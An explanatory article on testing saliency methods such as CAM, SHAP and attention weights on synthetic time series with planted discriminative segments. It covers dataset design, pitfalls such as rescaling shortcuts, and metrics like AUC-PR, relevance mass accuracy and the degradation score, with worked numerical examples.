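# Testing CAM, SHAP and Attention Weights on Synthetic Time Series with Planted Discriminative Segments

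## Time series classifiers, saliency maps and planted segments

A time series is a sequence of measurements ordered in time, such as the voltage on a patient's skin, the acceleration of a wrist, or the power draw of a washing machine. A time series classifier assigns a whole series to one of several classes. Many classifiers are neural networks, which output a class without any explanation of how they reached it. Attribution methods try to supply part of that explanation by scoring how important each input value is to the output. It is hard to check whether the scores are right. One way is to build artificial series in which the experimenter has chosen the segment that determines the class, train a network on them, and see whether the scores highlight that segment.

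Electrocardiograms (ECGs), which trace the heart's electrical activity, show why it matters which parts of a time series a classifier relies on. *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* (Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2020) released 21,837 ten-second ECGs, each with twelve leads that record the same heartbeats from different angles. If a network trained on these recordings labels one of them "myocardial infarction", a heart attack, the cardiologist who reads the result will want to know which seconds, in which leads, led to the label. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (2026) notes that this information matters most for conditions that doctors do not traditionally diagnose from an ECG, such as weakened pumping, because the doctor has no textbook pattern to check against.

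At 100 measurements per second, one such recording has 1,000 time points. Each lead is a channel, meaning one of the variables recorded in parallel. One channel at one time point is a cell, so the 12 leads give 12,000 cells. A saliency map is the set of scores an attribution method gives for one series, with one score per cell or, more coarsely, one per time point. Each map is for one class, so the same recording has different maps for "infarction" and "normal".

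### Why real recordings rarely give the answer

The labels in PTB-XL come from a list of 71 statements. They don't help the cardiologist because each label applies to the whole recording, and nobody marked the beats that justify it.

Without such marks, a good classifier's bad explanations can go unnoticed. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) ran twelve attribution methods on convolutional networks for nine ECG diagnoses. The networks' mean AUROC, a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, exceeded 0.95 for every diagnosis. Yet maps from different mathematical families of methods correlated poorly. Even a single method gave different maps when the team retrained the same network from another random start, with mean correlations of 0.41 to 0.65 for most methods. Real recordings don't show whether the retrained networks rely on different parts of the heartbeat,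 in which case their maps should differ, or the methods are unreliable.

Researchers often check a saliency map against medical knowledge. Many rhythm disorders show in the QRS complex, the tall spike of a heartbeat, so *TimeX++* (2024) treats the QRS interval as ground truth for its ECG data. *GRAIL* (2026) does the same for premature beats and reports that the QRS complex scored highest on 31 of 40. This is a sensible sanity check but weak evidence, because a network may not rely on the features a cardiologist would look at. In *Mixed Signals* (2026), ECG networks had learned to use recording artifacts as a shortcut, and the artifact alone flipped 75–91% of their infarction predictions. If a map of such a network highlighted the QRS complex, it would match a cardiologist's expectations but miss most of what drove the predictions.

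Outside checks of this kind also seem easy to pass. *A review of evaluation approaches for explainable AI with applications in cardiology* (2024) covers 27 papers that compared their explanations with a proxy, such as expert annotations or a second statistical model. It found no case in which the proxy contradicted the explanation. *ECG-XPLAIM* (2025), citing the same review, reports that 43% of the reviewed studies did not assess the quality of their explanations.

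The other substitute is a perturbation test, which alters the highest-scored inputs and measures how far the model's output falls. This at least involves the model. But the altered series may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output can fall because the input is unfamiliar, whether or not the altered part was important. Such tests can also rank random scores above real methods. *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* (2024) evaluated explanations on 15 real datasets for which no true explanation exists, and on one of the ECG datasets random scores beat three of the eight methods.

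### Planting the answer

Synthetic data avoid the problem of missing marks because the experimenter chooses where to put the class-distinguishing pattern. A program generates a background signal for each series, such as random noise, and adds the pattern to one stretch of it, called the planted segment. Since the segment's position is known, the program can also write out a ground-truth mask, with ones inside the segment and zeros outside.

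*xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) presents a Python package of the same name. In its worked example, each series has 100 time points of noise, and a pattern fills 30 of them at a random position. The pattern is a single smooth bump in one class and a short oscillation in the other. A series with one channel needs only a mask over time points, which *TimeSliver* (2026) stores as a string of zeros and ones as long as the series. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) used 50 channels and 50 time points and planted the signal in only some of the channels, so its mask has to cover 2,500 cells. A saliency map graded against such a mask can mark the right time points but the wrong channel.

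These series are much simpler than a heart trace, often on purpose. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) uses only one unbroken planted stretch per series, so that few other factors can explain an odd result. A method that succeeds on such series has therefore passed an easy test. Failure is more informative, provided that the network actually used the planted pattern.

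### From a series to a class score

A classification network outputs a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Most of the tests use one of three families of network, which compute these scores differently.

A convolutional network slides short filters along the series. At each position, a filter computes a weighted sum of the values in its window across all channels, using learned weights. These sums form a feature map, which is high wherever the series resembles the filter's pattern. Later layers run filters over earlier feature maps, so each position depends on a longer stretch of the input, and many networks shorten the maps along the way. The network of Arends and colleagues has 22 such layers with filters seven positions wide, and it halves the length every two layers. In the design most relevant to CAM, the network averages each of the last feature maps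 over time and computes each class score as a weighted sum of those averages. Since the first filters add the channels together, the last maps normally have a time axis but no channel axis. A temporal convolutional network (TCN) is a variant for long series.

A recurrent network processes the series one time point at a time and carries a state, a list of numbers, from each step to the next. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is the most common type in these tests. Its gates are multipliers between zero and one that set how much of the old state to keep and how much new input to add. The class scores typically come from the state after the last time point, so information from an early segment must be retained through every later update to affect them. Bidirectional versions process the series in both directions. *Enhancing cardiac disease prediction with explainable bidirectional LSTM*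 (2025) applies one to PTB-XL.

A transformer processes all positions at once. It turns each time point, or each short run of them, into a vector, adds an encoding of its position, and then updates every vector by mixing in information from the others. After several such layers, the network averages the vectors, or takes the one at a dedicated summary position, and computes the class scores from the result. Usually all channels at a time point enter the same vector, so the mixing runs only across time.

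### CAM, SHAP and attention weights

A class activation map (CAM) is a weighted sum of a convolutional network's last feature maps, using the weights that connect each map to the class in question. A position scores high when maps with large weights have high values there. Grad-CAM, the variant common in ECG work, computes the weights from gradients, so it works with more kinds of convolutional networks.

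An input's SHAP value is the average change in the model's output when that input is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the inputs. A reference value stands in for each input still hidden. The number of input combinations doubles with every added input, so in practice SHAP values are usually estimates. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) sorts 24 algorithms by how they remove inputs and how they keep the calculation tractable.

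An attention weight is a non-negative number that sets how much of one position's content a network mixes into another position or into a summary. A transformer already computes these weights for each prediction, which makes them a tempting basis for explanations. *Extracting Interpretable Local and Global Representations from Attention on Time Series* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2023) presents two methods based on them.

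CAM and SHAP are methods for explaining a prediction, whereas attention weights are part of the network's computation, and reading them as importance scores is an extra assumption.

### Information in the data and use by the model

"The part of the series that mattered" can mean either the part that carries class information or the part that the trained model used. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, treat these as two notions of ground truth and say an explanation has to match the model's behaviour, even where the model relies on a spurious correlation. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, had already drawn this distinction for SHAP values and argued that the right choice depends on the application. For example, someone rejected by a bank's model wants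 to know what the model did, while a biologist who fits a model to gene data wants to learn about the genes.

A ground-truth mask records where the class information lies, so using it to grade a saliency map assumes that the network used the marked region. Baer explicitly assumes that a highly accurate network probably relies on the planted pattern if nothing else separates the classes. *AttributionLab* (2023) objects that nothing guarantees this. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) also object that a fixed "correct" region for each input stays the same whichever model made the prediction, so comparing explanations with it cannot reflect differences in how models work.

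The objection is sound, but how much it matters depends on how the data are generated. If the label leaves no trace outside the planted segment, a network that classifies new series accurately must be using some of that segment, though not necessarily all of it. Ismail and colleagues add a constant to every informative cell for one class and subtract it for the other, so the cells are largely redundant and a network could classify the series from a fraction of them. They acknowledge that a model might not need all the informative inputs.

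The bigger danger is an unintended trace outside the segment. For example, the background might be noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a plateau of height 3 added over 30% of the time points in class A only. The plateau raises the mean of each class A series to about 0.9 and its standard deviation to about 1.7. Rescaling every series to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a routine step, then lowers the class A background to about −0.5 on average, while the class B background stays at 0. A network could now separate the classes from the background alone, and a perfectly faithful map of that network would score very poorly against the mask.

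A saliency method can also score better than it deserves. If it responds to large or abrupt values, it will highlight a tall plateau whatever the network has learned. Arends and colleagues tested for something close to this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer. Most of the twelve methods then produced maps unrelated to the originals, as they should. Three methods, none of them CAM or SHAP, produced maps that still had some correlation with the originals after every layer was random, so part of those maps had never depended on what the network had learned.

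### Precision and recall

A map can highlight too much or too little, so comparing it with a mask takes more than one number. The usual two are precision and recall. Ismail and colleagues describe precision as whether everything the map highlights is informative, and recall as whether the map highlights all the informative points. With a planted segment, precision is the share of highlighted points that lie inside the segment, and recall is the share of the segment that the map highlights.

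Suppose a series has 1,000 time points and the planted segment covers 100 of them. A map that highlights 50 points, all inside the segment, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%. A map that highlights 400 points, including the whole segment, has a precision of 25% and a recall of 100%. Highlighting the entire series also gives a recall of 100%, but precision drops to 10%, which is the prevalence, the share of points that the mask marks. Saliency scores are graded, so precision and recall depend on the cut-off above which a point counts as highlighted.

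Low recall should count less against a map than low precision. If the network needed only half of the planted segment, a faithful map will highlight only that half and have low recall. Ismail and colleagues note that some architectures use more of the informative inputs than others, so the same attribution method can have different recall on each. Low precision is harder to explain without an error in the map, at least when the classes differ only inside the segment. Even then, a network may compare a bump with the noise around it, in which case the surrounding points contribute to the class score although the mask marks them as zeros.

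## Building series with a known discriminative segment

In most datasets with a planted segment, each series is x = n + f, where n is a background signal spanning the whole series and f is a series of the same length that contains the class-distinguishing pattern in one window and is zero elsewhere. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* used this additive method in 2025, and Baer's package xaitimesynth automates it. Each choice made in constructing n and f affects which errors in a saliency map the test can catch.

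### The recipe step by step

The experimenter first chooses a background. The simplest is Gaussian noise, in which every value is an independent draw from a normal distribution. It has no shape of its own, so almost any smooth pattern stands out. Red noise makes the pattern harder to find, because each value keeps part of the previous one. That part is 90% by default in xaitimesynth's *Generators*, so values ten time points apart have a correlation of about 0.35, and the background has bumps of its own. The package can also generate random walks, seasonal waves and a heartbeat-like trace with its own QRS complexes, though according to its documentation, the trace is only for illustration.

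Next comes the pattern. The 2025 paper uses four, where A is the amplitude, L is the length of the window and t counts the time points inside it from 0 to L − 1:

- a level shift, f(t) = A
- a pulse, f(t) = A · exp(−(t − L/2)² / 2σ²), with σ = L/6
- a sine wave, f(t) = A · sin(2πt/10)
- a trend that rises from zero, f(t) = A · t/(L − 1)

The experimenter sets A and L, and either fixes the window's position or lets the program draw a new position for each series. The program then writes the pattern into f at that position, adds f to n, and stores a mask with L ones at the same position.

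The mask marks every point in the window, even where the pattern is weak. According to xaitimesynth's *Components*, a pulse drops to about 1% of its height at the edges of its window. For a pulse of amplitude 3, that is 0.03, far too little to see in noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the window has 30 time points, only about 15 of them have a pattern value above 1. A sine wave with a period of 10 crosses zero at every fifth time point, so six of the 30 masked points contain only noise. A map that followed either pattern exactly would miss part of the mask. A level shift fills its window evenly, but a network may need only the jump at either end, and the 2025 paper suggests that attribution methods may concentrate on those jumps.

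### One series from xaitimesynth

Baer's worked example uses two of these patterns, a pulse for class 0 and a sine wave of period 10 for class 1. Each has an amplitude of 3 and covers 30 of the 100 time points. The background is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose the program is building a class 0 series and draws time point 41, counting from 0, as the start. It writes the pulse into points 41 to 70 of f, with the peak at point 56, and leaves f at zero elsewhere. Then it adds the noise. If the noise at point 56 is −0.4, the series is 2.6 there. The mask is one at points 41 to 70 and zero elsewhere.

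The same definition produces 200 training series and, with a different random seed, 50 test series that are new to the network. xaitimesynth's *Data Structure* lists what the program returns: the series, their labels, a separate mask for each pattern, and the background and pattern of every series before the program added them together. Keeping these separate parts lets an experimenter rebuild a series with the same noise but without its pattern, and see whether the network's output changes.

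Finally, the example rescales the data to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which is the default according to xaitimesynth's *Usage Guide*. If it rescales each series separately, the background will differ between classes, as it did with the plateau in the earlier section. The pulse in class 0 raises the series mean by about 0.38 and the standard deviation to about 1.29. The sine wave in class 1 completes three full cycles, so it doesn't change the mean, but it raises the standard deviation to about 1.53. After rescaling, the background averages about −0.29 with a standard deviation of 0.78 in class 0, and 0 with a standard deviation of 0.65 in class 1.

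Baer warns in general terms that differences in signal statistics between classes can lead to shortcuts of this kind. The easiest fix is to turn off the rescaling, which the package allows, or to shift every series by the same amount and scale it by the same factor.

### Ten layouts on seven backgrounds

Ismail and colleagues planted a constant instead of a shape in their benchmark's 50-by-50 grids. They added the constant, µ (normally 1), for one class and subtracted it for the other. The generator fills every channel independently from one background process. Combining ten layouts of informative cells with seven background processes gives 70 datasets. In the benchmark, "feature" means a channel, as it does in two of the names below.

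| Layout | Where the informative cells lie | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Middle box | A block of channels and time points | Fixed or moving, each in a normal size (over 35% of cells) and a small size (under 10%) |
| Rare Time | Most channels, during a short window | Fixed or moving (under 5% of cells) |
| Rare Feature | A few channels, at most time points | Fixed or moving (under 5% of cells) |
| Positional Time | A time window specific to the class, in channels that vary between series | One |
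| Positional Feature | Channels specific to the class, at times that vary between series | One |

The normal middle box is the easy case, and its informative cells are highly redundant. On Gaussian noise, an informative cell averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Guessing the class from the sign of one cell is right 84% of the time, rising to 96% with the average of three cells and 99.9% with the average of nine. Ismail and colleagues report results for networks with an accuracy above 95%. In a middle box with more than 875 informative cells, a network could in principle exceed that accuracy using only three of them, and a faithful map would then have a recall close to zero.

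The small box reduces this redundancy. Fewer than 250 cells are informative, so a random map hits them less often and the network can ignore fewer of them, though there are still far more than it needs. In the moving versions, the box is in a different location in each series, so the map has to highlight a different location each time.

Rare Time and Rare Feature imitate anomalies in sensor data. Rare Time resembles a brief fault in nearly every sensor, while Rare Feature resembles a few sensors that are off for almost the whole series. Because at most 125 cells are informative, a Rare Time window that covers 40 channels can last at most three time points.

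Testing on both Rare Time and Rare Feature separates errors about time from errors about channels. Suppose each series has 50 channels, and the informative cells span 40 channels and 3 time points in Rare Time but 3 channels and 40 time points in Rare Feature, which makes 120 cells in each. A map that finds the right time points but highlights all 50 channels has a precision of 80% on Rare Time and 6% on Rare Feature. Anyone who tested only on Rare Time would think the method was good, even though Ismail and colleagues found that highlighting the wrong channels at the right time points is a typical error.

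In the positional layouts, the classes differ only in where the planted value appears. These layouts test whether a map can explain a decision that depends on when something happened, or in which channel.

A mask of the planted window can also mislead when the classes differ in where the window falls. If class A has its window early and class B has it late, a network can solve the task by checking only the early window, predicting A if the values there are raised and B otherwise. For a class B series, the evidence is then the lack of a signal in the early window, where the mask has zeros. A map that correctly highlighted the early window would get a precision of 0%.

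Ismail and colleagues use several backgrounds besides Gaussian noise: a sine wave with noise, a wave whose amplitude and frequency vary, a mixture of Gaussian processes (random curves with a chosen smoothness), and three autoregressive processes, in which each value depends on earlier ones. The most elaborate is NARMA, a nonlinear process that multiplies the last value by a sum of the ten most recent values.

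Because µ stays at 1 for every background, the difficulty changes with the background. In the simplest autoregressive process, each value is 0.9 times the last one plus fresh noise, and the values have a standard deviation of about 2.3. Classifying from a single informative cell is then correct only 67% of the time, compared with 84% on Gaussian noise. A lower score on this background could therefore be due to its smoothness or to the weaker signal, and the two effects cannot be separated with this design. Some networks failed to learn some of the datasets, and Ismail and colleagues leave those results blank.

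### Combined trends and quiet stretches

In most of these layouts, each informative cell is enough to identify the class. *Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency* (Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets in which the classifier has to recognise something more like a pattern. The datasets were designed to test TimeX, an explainer that trains a second network to imitate the classifier. Every series starts from a NARMA background, and each dataset has four classes, 5,000 training series and 1,000 test series.

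FreqShapes has one channel and 50 time points. Its spikes point either up or down and recur every 10 or 17 time points, which gives four classes. A single spike shows the direction, but to determine the spacing a network has to compare the positions of two spikes or detect that no spike occurs 10 time points after the first. The mask marks only the spikes, so a map that also highlights the gap between them loses precision, even though the gap helps distinguish the two spacings.

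SeqComb-UV has one channel and 200 time points. Class 0 has no planted trends. For the other classes, the generator picks two stretches that do not overlap, each 10 to 20 time points long, and gives each a rising or falling trend with an added wave of random wavelength. Class 1 has two rising trends, class 2 has two falling ones, and class 3 has one of each. The mask covers both stretches, or 10–20% of the series. SeqComb-MV assigns each stretch to one of four channels at random. The stretches then cover only 2.5–5% of the cells in the channel-by-time grid, and an accurate map must highlight the right channel as well as the right time points.

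LowVar replaces part of the background instead of adding to it. Each series has two channels, and the generator fills one segment of one channel with low-variance Gaussian noise whose mean is either 1.5 or −1.5. The channel and the sign of the mean determine which of the four classes the series belongs to. All four classes contain a low-variance segment, so the low variance indicates the segment's location but not the class. Queen and colleagues argue that a simple change-point detector could not find this segment, because it does not stand out from the rest of the series as an anomaly.

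LowVar is a good counterpart to tall bumps because a method that only picks out large or abrupt values should do badly when the segment varies less than the rest of the series. However, the design doesn't force the network to measure variance, since a run of values around 1.5 in one channel may be enough to identify the class.

### Fixed or random position

Placing the segment at the same position in every series makes a test easy to run and inspect. The network learns quickly, and the experimenter can average the attribution maps of many series to see whether they peak in the right place. A fixed position also suits some real data, such as heartbeats that have already been cut out and aligned.

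When only one class contains the planted pattern, a network does not have to recognise the pattern to tell the classes apart. The example in xaitimesynth's *Data Structure* puts a pulse of amplitude 2 at time points 30 to 69 in class 1, on noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and leaves class 0 as pure noise. Before rescaling, a network that predicted class 1 whenever the value at the pulse's peak exceeded 1 would be right about 98% of the time, using only one of the 40 time points marked by the mask.

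Fixing the segment's position also prevents the test from detecting an attribution method that ignores the series. A method that returned the same map for every input, with high values at points 30 to 69, would get a perfect score.

Random positions deal with both problems, which is why *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* uses them throughout. But a constant map still has some advantage. With 100 time points and a window of 30, there are 71 possible starting points. If all are equally likely, the segment covers each time point in the middle in 42% of series, but the first time point in only 1.4%. A map that always highlights the middle will therefore beat chance on average, so a constant map is a better baseline than a random one.

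Placing the segment at random positions in both classes also means its timing carries no information about the class, so the test can't detect a method that would fail when timing matters. Detecting such a method requires something like the positional layouts.

### One cue or several

With one pattern per class, a bad map is fairly easy to interpret because the network has no second cue to use instead. But when there are only two classes, a network can always identify one by the absence of the other's pattern. In Baer's example, it could learn to detect the sine wave and assign every series without one to class 0. The pulse would then play no part in the prediction, so a faithful map of a class 0 series need not highlight it.

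Adding a class with no pattern prevents this, because a series without a sine wave could then contain either a pulse or nothing. Queen and colleagues include such a class in SeqComb, following advice from earlier work on graph data. The empty class helps less if it is one of only two, because half the series then have no planted segment to compare their maps with.

A test with a single cue cannot detect a method that fails when two parts of a series matter only in combination. SeqComb is meant to cover this case, and Queen and colleagues describe it as a task in which the network must identify both trends in each series. That seems true only of class 3. A network can classify every series correctly by checking whether it contains a rising trend and whether it contains a falling one. A series with a rising trend and no falling trend belongs to class 1, so its second rising trend is redundant.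 A faithful map might highlight only one of the two and lose half its recall.

Queen and colleagues give recall less weight than precision because they consider their signals redundant. An experimenter who wants a meaningful recall score could score class 3 separately, since neither trend can replace the other in that class.

### Amplitude and length

A strong pattern makes the network accurate, and the mask is of little use if the network is inaccurate. In one dataset from the 2025 paper, both classes contain the same pattern over 60 of 150 time points, with amplitude 1 in class 0 and 2 in class 1. When the pattern was a sine wave, both convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, were almost always right. When it was a pulse, ResNet reached 90% accuracy and InceptionTime only 72%. When a network is wrong that often, a poor map may accurately reflect that the network never learned to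 find the pulse.

A strong pattern makes the test too easy, because a method can score well without using the network. If a level shift of height 3 covers 30% of a series with noise of standard deviation 1, highlighting every value above 1.5 gives 86% precision and 93% recall. With a shift of height 1 and a cut-off of 0.5, precision is 49% and recall is 69%. Reporting the scores from thresholding next to those of CAM, SHAP and attention weights would show how much those methods improve on it.

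A different problem arises when the classes differ in pattern length. In some of the 2025 paper's datasets, both classes contain the same pattern with amplitude 2, but it lasts 30 time points in class 0 and 60 in class 1. For a sine wave, the first 30 time points of the long version look just like the short version, so a network could tell the classes apart by concentrating on the later part or on the point where the wave stops. A map showing this would score lower because the mask marks the whole window in both classes.

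The authors acknowledge that networks may rely on sparse markers such as change points, in which case the scores would understate the quality of the maps. In most of their datasets, differences in amplitude and length also made the maps fit the mask better for one class than the other, which an average over both classes hides.

### One channel or many

Single-channel series are the easiest to plot and check by eye, and any error in the map must be an error in timing. But they can't be used to test whether a method confuses channels. A method that passes on one channel may still be useless for a 12-lead ECG if it marks the right second in all twelve leads, including those without the discriminative segment.

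With several channels, the experimenter also has to decide how they relate to each other. xaitimesynth's *Package Overview* describes two settings for this. "Shared location" puts the pattern at the same time points in every channel that has it, and "shared randomness" gives all channels the same random values. Ismail and colleagues generate each channel independently. This keeps the mask accurate, because channels without the constant contain no information about the class. But ECG leads are far from independent, so such tests can't show how a method behaves on them.

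Making the channels similar can also cause a problem if two channels have identical noise and only one contains the pattern. A network can subtract one channel from the other, which cancels the noise and leaves the pattern. The channel without the pattern is then essential to the prediction, even though the mask is zero for all of its cells.

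## Scoring a saliency map against the planted segment

Researchers avoid choosing a single cut-off for precision and recall by either combining the results for every cut-off or using the saliency scores directly. Ismail and colleagues do the latter, weighting precision and recall by saliency. These metrics can lead to different conclusions about the same map.

A series of ten time points is enough to show how. The planted segment covers points 4 to 6, and an attribution method gives these scores:

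| Time point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The method ranks two of the planted points highest, but it wrongly gives a high score to point 8, which is outside the segment, and a low score to point 5, which is inside it.

### Seven scores for one map

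To calculate AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve, the experimenter lowers the cut-off and records precision and recall at each step. At a cut-off of 0.9, only point 4 is highlighted, so precision is 1 and recall is 1/3. At 0.8, point 6 is also highlighted, and recall rises to 2/3. Adding point 8 at 0.7 lowers precision to 2/3. At 0.3, point 5 is added, so the whole segment is highlighted and precision is 3/4.

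Average precision, a common estimate of the area, averages the precision at the three steps where a planted point enters, which gives (1 + 1 + 3/4) / 3, or about 0.92. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* instead joins the points of the curve with straight lines, which gives about 0.90.

A random map has an AUC-PR close to the prevalence, which is 0.3 in this example. The same paper corrects for this with the formula

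corrected AUC-PR = (AUC-PR − prevalence) / (1 − prevalence).

The map's score of 0.92 then becomes (0.92 − 0.30) / 0.70, or about 0.89. On the corrected scale, 1 is perfect, 0 is what a random map gets on average, and a negative value is worse than random. Without the correction, a score of 0.5 would be poor if the segment filled half the series but very good if it filled a twentieth.

AUC-ROC is the probability that a randomly chosen planted point has a higher score than a randomly chosen unplanted one. The example has 3 × 7 = 21 such pairs, and the planted point scores higher in all of them except the pair of points 5 and 8, so AUC-ROC is 20/21, or 0.95. AUC-ROC is too lenient when the segment is short, although a random map's score of 0.5 at any prevalence makes it look easier to compare across datasets. Suppose 50 of 1,000 time points are planted and a map gives its 50 highest scores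 to unplanted points. If the planted points outrank the other 900, AUC-ROC is still 0.95, while average precision is 0.31.

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) proposed two more metrics in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, for a network that answers questions about images of rendered scenes. The mask is the object each question is about. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total score that falls inside the mask. In the example, the planted points add up to 2.0 and the whole map to 3.4, so mass accuracy is 0.59. Half of the score outside the mask comes from point 8, and the other half from six points with scores too low to count as highlighted. Subtracting 0.1 from every score, so that the lowest is zero, raises mass accuracy to 0.71 without changing the order of the points. Comparing methods by mass accuracy therefore requires rescaling all their maps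 in the same way.

Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-scoring points that lie inside the mask, where K is the number of planted points. The three highest scores are at points 4, 6 and 8, and two of these points are inside the mask, so rank accuracy is 2/3.

The pointing game checks only whether the highest score lies inside the mask. It does here, so the map gets 1. A map with one correct peak and nine meaningless values would also get 1.

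Normalised discounted cumulative gain, NDCG@n, is also computed from the first n places in the ranking, where n is the number of planted points, but it gives more weight to the top ones. In the standard formula, place i has weight 1 / log₂(i + 1), so the first three places have weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.5. If planted points fill only the first two, the total is 1.63 out of a possible 2.13, which gives a score of 0.77. *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) subtracted from the score when a highly ranked item was evidence against the class. A mask of ones and zeros doesn't record such evidence, so the version for planted segments has no deductions.

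Three changes to the map show which errors each metric misses. The first makes point 8 an extreme outlier. The second raises the other six unplanted points to just below point 5, which makes the heat map look washed out. The third lowers point 5, a planted point, to zero, which puts it at the bottom of the ranking.

| Metric | Original map | Point 8 raised to 7.0 | Six unplanted points set to 0.29 | Point 5 lowered to 0 |
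|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC-PR (average precision) | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Corrected AUC-PR | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| AUC-ROC | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Pointing game | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| NDCG@n | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Rank accuracy is the same in every column because the three highest scores are always at points 4, 6 and 8. Only mass accuracy changes for the washed-out map, since the other metrics depend only on the order of the scores. For the same reason, only mass accuracy depends on the size of the outlier. Raising point 8 to 1.0 instead of 7.0 would lower the order-based metrics by the same amounts, but mass accuracy only to 0.54. Arras and colleagues found that mass accuracy varied more from image to image than rank accuracy did, which they attribute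 to a few pixels with very high values. The lost planted point clearly changes AUC-PR and AUC-ROC but barely affects mass accuracy. Reporting corrected AUC-PR together with mass accuracy would reveal all three errors.

No metric in the table takes time into account. Moving the stray 0.7 from point 8 to point 7, right next to the segment, would leave every score unchanged, although a near miss is much less misleading than a peak somewhere else. With several channels, a highlighted cell at the right time but in the wrong channel counts the same as any other cell outside the segment. All the metrics except the pointing game and mass accuracy also penalise a map for leaving out planted points that the network may not have needed. Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025) raise this objection to precision and recall in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution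 validation*.

### What to do with negative scores

Some methods give negative scores to inputs that lowered the class score. A planted point can correctly receive a negative score, for instance when noise makes its value look more like the other class. The experimenter has to decide whether a large negative score counts as important before comparing the saliency map with a mask.

Suppose a second method gives the ten points the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.9, −0.8, 0.7, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. If the experimenter ranks the points by absolute value, the three planted points rank highest and average precision is 1, better than the first method's 0.92. If the experimenter instead sets negative scores to zero, point 5 drops to last place and average precision falls to 0.77. The first map has no negative scores, so its average precision stays at 0.92 and the first method now scores higher.

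Published tests treat negative scores differently. Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2024), in *Improving the Evaluation and Actionability of Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series*, set them to zero before calculating average precision and AUC-ROC. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining scores across an image's colour channels, some of which discard negative values, and reported the best result for each method. The best result shows what a method can achieve, but someone explaining a real prediction has no ground-truth mask for choosing the best setting.

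The sign also matters when there is no mask. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) tested explanation methods, including integrated gradients, on a network that predicts deaths in hospital from patient records. A gradient measures how much the output changes when an input value changes slightly. Integrated gradients averages the gradient for each value along a path from a reference input to the actual one, then multiplies that average by how far the value moved.

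Jang and colleagues masked the 10% of points with the highest scores and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, so a lower figure is better. When they ranked integrated gradients' scores by absolute value, 97.4% of predictions stayed the same, which was worse than the 93.0% for a newer method, Extrmask. Ranking by signed value lowered the figure for integrated gradients to 85.5%, the best in the comparison.

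Both maps came from the same method. With absolute values, the top 10% includes both points that raised the output and points that lowered it, so their effects partly cancel when they are masked together. Jang and colleagues therefore mask points one at a time and add up the size of every change. On that measure, the absolute ranking scored 0.34, the signed ranking 0.25 and Extrmask 0.20 (higher is better). They acknowledge that alternating between positive and negative points would inflate the total.

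Of the three methods, SHAP is the one most affected by the choice between absolute values and positive scores. Attention weights are never negative, and Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero in its last step. SHAP values can be negative, so keeping only positive scores discards part of the SHAP map but nothing from the other two. Absolute values are suited to testing which points influenced the output, while positive scores are suited to testing which points supported the predicted class. A mask doesn't determine which of these to test, so it is safest to report both.

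### Perturbation tests and the degradation score

A perturbation test needs no mask. The experimenter replaces the highest-scored points first, one by one or in blocks, and records the model's output for the class after each step. The experimenter then restarts from the original series and replaces the lowest-scored points first. If the map is right, the output should fall quickly in the first run and slowly in the second.

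The degradation score is the average gap between the two runs:

DS = (1/m) · Σ (P_low,i − P_high,i)

Here m is the number of steps, and P_low,i and P_high,i are the class probabilities after i replacements, starting with the lowest-scored and highest-scored points respectively. The score lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose a network gives the ten-point series a probability of 0.96 for its class. Replacing points 4, 6 and 8 one after another lowers this to 0.70, 0.40 and 0.35. Doing the same with three of the points that scored 0.1 lowers it to 0.95, 0.94 and 0.93. The gaps between the two sequences are 0.25, 0.54 and 0.58, so the degradation score, their mean, is 0.46. Replacing point 8, the one outside the segment, lowers the probability by only 0.05.

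The second run controls for the effect of unfamiliar input. Šimić and colleagues saw class probabilities jump from 1 to 0 after minimal changes, regardless of how relevant the altered points were. In that situation, any map would score highly on the first run alone, but the gap between the two runs would be close to zero. A low degradation score can therefore mean a bad map or a bad replacement value, and plotting the two runs separately helps show which.

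Šimić and colleagues also criticise the score for weighting all steps equally. A gap that opens at the first replacements is better evidence of a correct ranking than one that opens late, so their version gives early steps more weight.

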